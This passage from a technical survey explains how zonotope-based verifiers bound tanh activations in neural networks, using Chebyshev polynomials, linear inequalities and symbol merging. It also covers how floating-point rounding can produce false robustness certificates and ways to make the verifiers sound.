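Raising the polynomial's degree reduces the error only if the polynomial is of a suitable kind. A Taylor polynomial matches the function and its derivatives at one point but can be far off elsewhere. Sanchirico, Jiao and Nataraj (2020), in *AMITE*, note that the Taylor series of tanh at 0 converges only for |x| < π/2, and derive a different polynomial expansion that works on an interval of any chosen size and has an exact formula for its error.

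The limit of π/2 comes from the complex numbers, where tanh becomes infinite at ±iπ/2. A Taylor series converges only up to the distance of the nearest such point, even if the function is smooth along the whole real line. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, replace it with a polynomial that agrees with the function at the Chebyshev nodes, which are spread over the entire interval. If w is half the interval's width, the error for degree N is at most

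max|f⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾|·wᴺ⁺¹ / ((N + 1)!·2ᴺ)

For N = 1 this is Kiel's bound for lines.

Xie and Alanwar compare Chebyshev and Taylor polynomials for the sigmoid on [−4, 4], which is tanh on [−2, 2] after rescaling. The best line has an error of 0.0995. Their Chebyshev polynomials reduce this to 0.031 at degree 4 and 0.0018 at degree 8, while Taylor polynomials of the same degrees have errors of 0.82 and 2.1. The required degree grows roughly in proportion to the interval's width, so wide intervals still require many terms.

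### Cutting corners with inequalities

A constrained zonotope keeps the affine forms and adds linear inequalities that the noise symbols must satisfy. For each ReLU whose input interval crosses zero, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* adds two inequalities, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, where x is the input and y is the output. Both hold for every real input, so adding them is sound. On [−1, 2], they reduce the parallelogram to a triangle with half the area, which is the smallest convex set containing the graph of ReLU on that interval.

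With inequalities, adding up absolute coefficients no longer gives the tightest bounds, because the symbols can't all reach their extremes independently. Computing each exact bound requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. PyRAT instead multiplies each inequality's left-hand side by a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and subtracts the product from the quantity to be bounded from below. This never raises the quantity where the inequalities hold, so the ordinary lower bound of the result is valid for any choice of multipliers. PyRAT uses gradient ascent to find multipliers that give a tighter bound.

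In the DeepPoly example, the best parallel lines bound the sum of a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to [−1, 3]. Because a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, subtracting both from the sum gives a valid lower bound of 0, which is the true minimum. The upper bound stays at 3 instead of the true 2, because these inequalities remove nothing from the top of the parallelograms.

Inequalities on the symbols also allow neuron splits, since each case, z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0, is such an inequality. PyRAT uses them to split ReLU neurons.

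*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, from November 2026, measures the gain in a verifier that bounds how far the output of a network with low-precision weights and activations can differ from the original network's output. The verifier collects the inequalities from all layers and solves two linear programs for each output. If a program takes more than two seconds, the verifier uses the ordinary bound instead.

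Across 150 tests on collision-avoidance networks, the inequalities reduced the average width of the bounds from 361.1 to 230.0 and increased the average time from 0.002 to 0.382 seconds. The widths fell by 36% to 39% at every perturbation size. One or two more inequalities for each rounded activation changed the widths by less than 0.6%, so the simplest inequalities gave nearly all the benefit. An existing method based on symbolic bounds had a smaller average width, 145.3, but gave looser bounds for the two smallest perturbations.

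Neither of these papers applies inequalities to tanh. PyRAT keeps an ordinary zonotope for the sigmoid, and the quantisation work covers only ReLU and its rounded version. The method would carry over, because any line that stays on one side of the curve gives a valid inequality. On [−1, 2], two natural choices are

y ≤ tanh(2) and y ≤ 0.816x + 0.055

where the second is the tangent from the left endpoint. Together they reduce the area of the minimax parallelogram from 1.195 to 0.752, well below the 1.111 of the best pair of lines. The first also puts the exact upper limit of tanh into the form itself, where a separately stored interval can't. But every tanh neuron would need such inequalities, so the linear programs would be larger than for ReLU.

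## Keeping the abstraction sound in floating-point arithmetic

The formulas for α, β and γ are sound in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds almost every result. The 64-bit format keeps 53 significant binary digits, so rounding can change the result of one operation by about one part in 10¹⁶. The 32-bit format, the usual default for neural networks, keeps 24 digits, so the change can be about 6 parts in 10⁸. The smallest γ for a given slope leaves no margin for rounding error, because the curve touches both edges of the parallelogram. If γ rounds down, the parallelogram excludes part of the curve.

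### Endpoints and the tanh routine

The first rounding errors arise before the verifier chooses a line, when it computes the bounds l and u by adding up coefficients. Stolfi and de Figueiredo therefore require outward rounding, with l rounded down and u rounded up. Processors can do this for basic arithmetic, but Kiel notes that standard maths libraries do not follow the chosen rounding direction when they evaluate functions such as tanh.

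The accuracy of tanh also depends on the library. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) compares two C libraries. CORE-MATH returns the representable number nearest to the true value, while MUSL guarantees only that the error is small. Rounding can also break properties that a proof relies on. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), always increases in exact arithmetic, but its 32-bit version falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. An output range computed only from the endpoints of the input interval could then exclude a value that the program returns. Manino and colleagues checked 57 such properties of common activations on all 32-bit inputs, and 13 failed.

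A verifier therefore needs guaranteed bounds on tanh at each point it evaluates. Kiel's library gets them from interval arithmetic. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that uses MPFR, a high-precision library that can round a function's value up or down. For large batches, the verifier interpolates between tabulated values and adds h²·max|f″|/8 to cover the interpolation error, where h is the table's spacing. For tanh, keeping that error below 10⁻¹⁰ requires a spacing of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly 620,000 entries between 0 and 20.

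### Inexact slopes and stationary points

As with the inexact tangent point earlier, the abstraction stays sound despite an error in the slope α if the verifier recomputes β and γ for the slope it stores, because every slope has a sound β and γ. The verifier needs an upper bound on M and a lower bound on m for that slope. It can then round β in either direction and set γ to the larger of M − β and β − m, using the bounds in place of M and m and rounding up.

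Shortcuts that assume the ideal slope are unsafe once the slope is rounded. For example, checking the residual at only one endpoint works only with the exact secant slope. If the stored slope is off by h, the residual's values at the two endpoints differ by h(u − l), so the verifier has to check both. The min-range formulas assume that α is at most the derivative everywhere on the interval, so the verifier should round α down.

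An error in a stationary point is more dangerous, because it always makes γ too small. If the residual peaks at x* and the verifier evaluates it at a nearby point x̃, the result is below the true maximum M. For tanh, the shortfall is tiny, at most 0.385(x̃ − x*)², because the residual is flat at its peak.

A tangent gives a safe correction without requiring the exact location of the peak. To the right of zero tanh is concave, so its tangent at x̃ > 0 lies above the curve, and

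r(x) ≤ r(x̃) + (f′(x̃) − α)(x − x̃) for every x in [0, u]

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its larger end value is an upper bound on the residual over [0, u]. If the interval extends to the left of zero, the residual is convex there, so its maximum over [l, 0] is at l or 0. The same argument with signs reversed gives a lower bound on m.

For slope 0.6 on [−1, 2], the residual peaks at x* ≈ 0.7455, where M = 0.185157. Evaluating the residual at 0.75 gives 0.185149, which is too low. The tangent at 0.75 gives an upper bound of 0.1877. If bisection has already shown that the peak lies between 0.74 and 0.75, the verifier needs the tangent only on that interval, and the bound improves to 0.18518.

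A Lipschitz bound is simpler but looser. The residual's slope here never exceeds 0.6 in magnitude, so M is at most 0.185149 + 0.6 × 0.01, which rounds up to 0.1912. Kern and colleagues use the same kind of bound to build SLiR's envelopes. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error in x̃ is typically only about 10⁻¹⁵, so both corrections add almost nothing to γ.

The tangent bound also protects against larger mistakes. With the misprinted arctan formula mentioned earlier, the verifier would evaluate the residual at 0.564 and get a bound of 0.372, which is twice the true maximum but still keeps the proof sound.

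### Rounding a coefficient that several forms share

In interval arithmetic, rounding outwards is always safe. Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out that rounding a coefficient of an affine form in either direction can be wrong if another form contains the same noise symbol.

Suppose a computer keeps two decimals and calculates w = x/3, where x = ε₁. The exact coefficient is 0.333…. Rounding it up to 0.34 makes the range of w slightly too wide, but it is still unsound because the form for 0.34x − w becomes exactly zero, while the true value can be as large as 0.0067. Rounding down to 0.33 is also unsound, since the form for 0.33x − w becomes zero while the true value can reach 0.0033.

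The remedy is to round the coefficient either way and add a fresh symbol for the error:

ŵ = 0.33ε₁ + 0.01ε₂

The coefficient of ε₂ must be at least the sum of all the rounding errors in the form. Rounding this coefficient up is safe because no other form contains ε₂.

An activation already adds an error symbol, so its coefficient γ can absorb the rounding errors of both that step and the preceding affine layer. If rounding adds a term of size ρ to the weighted sum entering a neuron, the output contains αρ times that rounding symbol plus γ times the error symbol. If no other form uses the weighted sum, a single symbol with coefficient αρ + γ can replace both without loosening any bound.

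Singh and colleagues instead store every coefficient in DeepZ as an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. They add further error values because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. In the example, w becomes [0.33, 0.34]ε₁, which contains the exact form. This needs no extra symbols, but it doubles the storage, and the rounding part no longer cancels, so subtracting w from itself gives [−0.01, 0.01]ε₁ instead of zero. When a slope is inexact, DeepZ likewise encloses the ideal slope in an interval rather than recomputing the offset for a stored slope.

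In INTLAB, Rump and Kashiwagi calculate each coefficient as an interval, store the midpoint and add the radius to a separate rounding term. Because this term can only grow, INTLAB can also turn it into a fresh symbol. They compare the two options on the Hénon map, a formula in two variables whose output becomes its next input. Plain intervals became infinite after 46 steps, and affine forms with a separate rounding term did so after 74. With fresh symbols, the ranges stayed small for all 500 steps shown. For systems of linear equations, the choice between the two options made no significant difference.

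### Very narrow and saturated intervals

The secant slope is (tanh(u) − tanh(l)) / (u − l). When l and u are close, rounding errors in tanh(l) and tanh(u) can dominate the difference between them. Near x = 1, that difference can be wrong by about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit arithmetic, which changes the slope by about 0.0001 for an interval of width 10⁻¹² and by about 0.1 for width 10⁻¹⁵. Between neighbouring 64-bit numbers just above 1, the computed slope is either 0 or 0.5, while the true slope is 0.42.

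Even so, a badly wrong slope barely affects γ. The earlier bound for a slope error of h is h(u − l)/2, and the factor u − l cancels the division by u − l in h, leaving about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for any width.

Invalid operations are the main problem. If rounding pushes the slope above 1, the formula for the stationary points takes the square root of a negative number. If l = u, the secant slope is 0/0. Both operations return NaN ("not a number"), and any "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false. A program that reports failure only when a bound is below zero will therefore report success when the bound is NaN. The verifier in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* avoids this by treating every overflow or invalid operation as a failed proof.

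DeepZ has a separate case for l = u, and Trapiello and colleagues state their lemma only for l < u. Neither condition prevents a secant formula from losing accuracy in subtraction when l and u are close but unequal. A simple safeguard is to use the derivative at the midpoint as the slope for any interval narrower than, say, 10⁻⁶. The curve then stays within 0.097(u − l)² < 10⁻¹³ of its tangent. This needs no division or stationary points. ReLU doesn't have the problem, because its secant slope u/(u − l) is needed only when l and u have opposite signs, and then the subtraction loses no accuracy.

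Tanh causes a different problem when its input is large. The nearest representable number to tanh(x) is exactly 1 once x exceeds about 19.06 in 64-bit arithmetic, or 9.01 in 32-bit arithmetic. On [20, 30], a program that ignores rounding would compute slope 0, M = m = 1 and γ = 0. The resulting abstraction contains only the value 1, so it excludes the true value at 20, which is about 1 − 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Setting γ to 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ makes the abstraction sound again.

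The derivative 1 − tanh²(x) loses its accuracy even earlier. At x = 18.5, it comes out 30% too high in 64-bit arithmetic, which is the unsafe direction for the min-range slope. The equivalent formula

4e⁻²ˣ/(1 + e⁻²ˣ)², for x ≥ 0

avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The stationary points have a similar problem when α is very small, since √(1 − α) rounds to 1 and its artanh is infinite. Writing the positive stationary point as ln((1 + √(1 − α))/√α) removes it.

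### Merging error symbols

Because every tanh neuron adds an error symbol, verifiers for large networks or long feedback loops merge the least important ones.

In a single affine form, a verifier can replace the terms 0.02ε₁ − 0.01ε₂ with 0.03ε₃. The new coefficient is the sum of the absolute values, rounded up, so 0.03ε₃ can take every value the old terms could. When several forms contain the merged symbols, each form needs its own new symbol. If x contains 0.1ε₁ and y contains 0.1ε₂, replacing both terms with 0.1ε₃ would make them cancel in x − y, although the real errors are independent.

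Merging k symbols across n forms therefore creates up to n new ones and helps only if k is larger than n. In the earlier 6 × 500 tanh network, merging all 3,000 error symbols after the sixth layer leaves 784 + 500 = 1,284 symbols.

Merging error symbols can prevent terms from cancelling later. If x and y both contain 0.1ε₁, that term vanishes from x − y, but after merging it contributes ±0.2. Rump and Kashiwagi warn that even a term with a very small coefficient may matter later, so coefficient size is an imperfect guide to which symbols to merge.

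Kiel's library offers two more drastic options. One keeps a single error term per quantity, and the other keeps three, one each for positive errors, negative errors and errors of either sign. Both keep the number of terms fixed however long the computation runs, but they lose cancellation between errors from the start.

Creating fewer symbols is better still. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* does this for networks that round each activation to an integer and then clamp it to a fixed range. Rounding alone can be abstracted with slope 1, offset 0 and error 0.5. Abstracting rounding and clamping separately would add two symbols per neuron, so the verifier treats them as a single function and adds only one symbol.

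### False proofs caused by rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, made MIPVerify, a complete verifier, give wrong results. They took a photograph or an image of a digit and changed its brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then found an image within the allowed perturbation that the network almost misclassified, and added random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel. Rounding inside the network then changed the label. They tested five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, and had to search for a separate image for each because the rounding errors differed.

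Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN gave a wrong result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* presents networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't prevent such failures, because the deployed network still rounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a formal correctness proof. For 32-bit ReLU networks, the paper reports false certificates at perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. These perturbations are far too small to matter in practice, and a search at the usual sizes found no false certificates.

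Rounding errors led to false certificates for networks with manipulated weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers cause large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. On a network for colour photographs, the same manipulation produced false certificates for at least 7.9% of the certified images. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for ordinary networks, but a serious one when the verifier checks a network from an untrusted source.

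### Covering the deployed network's rounding

Outward rounding guarantees only that a verifier's bounds contain the exact mathematical result, which is the guarantee *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* describes. PyRAT uses the most pessimistic rounding for each operation, but only on CPUs, and users can turn this off for speed. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and CORA assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

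In a slide presentation, the car-parts maker Continental (2026) gives an example of how the order of addition can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2, while (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³. A verifier that adds in the first order gets an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2, which excludes the output of a network that adds in the second. Continental also announces two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for different orders.

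A zonotope verifier can account for the network's rounding by enlarging its error terms. Without overflow or underflow, the computed sum of n products wᵢxᵢ in 32-bit arithmetic differs from the exact sum by at most about n·2⁻²⁴·Σ|wᵢxᵢ|, regardless of the order of addition. For 500 inputs from tanh neurons and weights averaging 0.05 in magnitude, this bound is at most about 0.0007, compared with a minimax error of 0.055 for one tanh neuron on [−1, 1]. The verifier must also add the tanh routine's own error to γ. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar layer-by-layer analysis to bound the verifier's own truncation errors in fixed-point arithmetic.

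These allowances can grow quickly with depth. Murray measured the effect on GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, and on a new certifier that keeps the network's exact Lipschitz constant and subtracts one overall bound on rounding error from the safety margin. The table gives the percentage of test images that each tool certified and the network classified correctly:

| Dataset | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit |
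|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.09 | 90.46 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 49.43 | 0.02 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 41.26 | 0.02 | 35.95 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 74.46 | 0.00 | 75.37 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 54.54 | 0.00 | 71.25 | 70.06 |

The two tools allow differently shaped perturbations, so it is only fair to compare the two columns for the same tool. Neither tool lost any certificates for networks that run in 64-bit arithmetic.

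Murray's theory doesn't yet cover tanh or sigmoid, because it requires activations that a computer can evaluate without rounding. Murray expects that including them would add one more term to the error bound.

Moscato, Muñoz and Smith, in *Affine Arithmetic and Applications to Real-Number Proving*, verified the rules of affine arithmetic in the proof assistant PVS, including the rule that a new noise symbol must not already be in use. Their proofs cover polynomials, and extending them to tanh would require an approximation of tanh with a proven error bound.

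Another approach is to verify the network's program code directly, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%. Giving the tools explicit code for tanh and other library functions improved the results only slightly.
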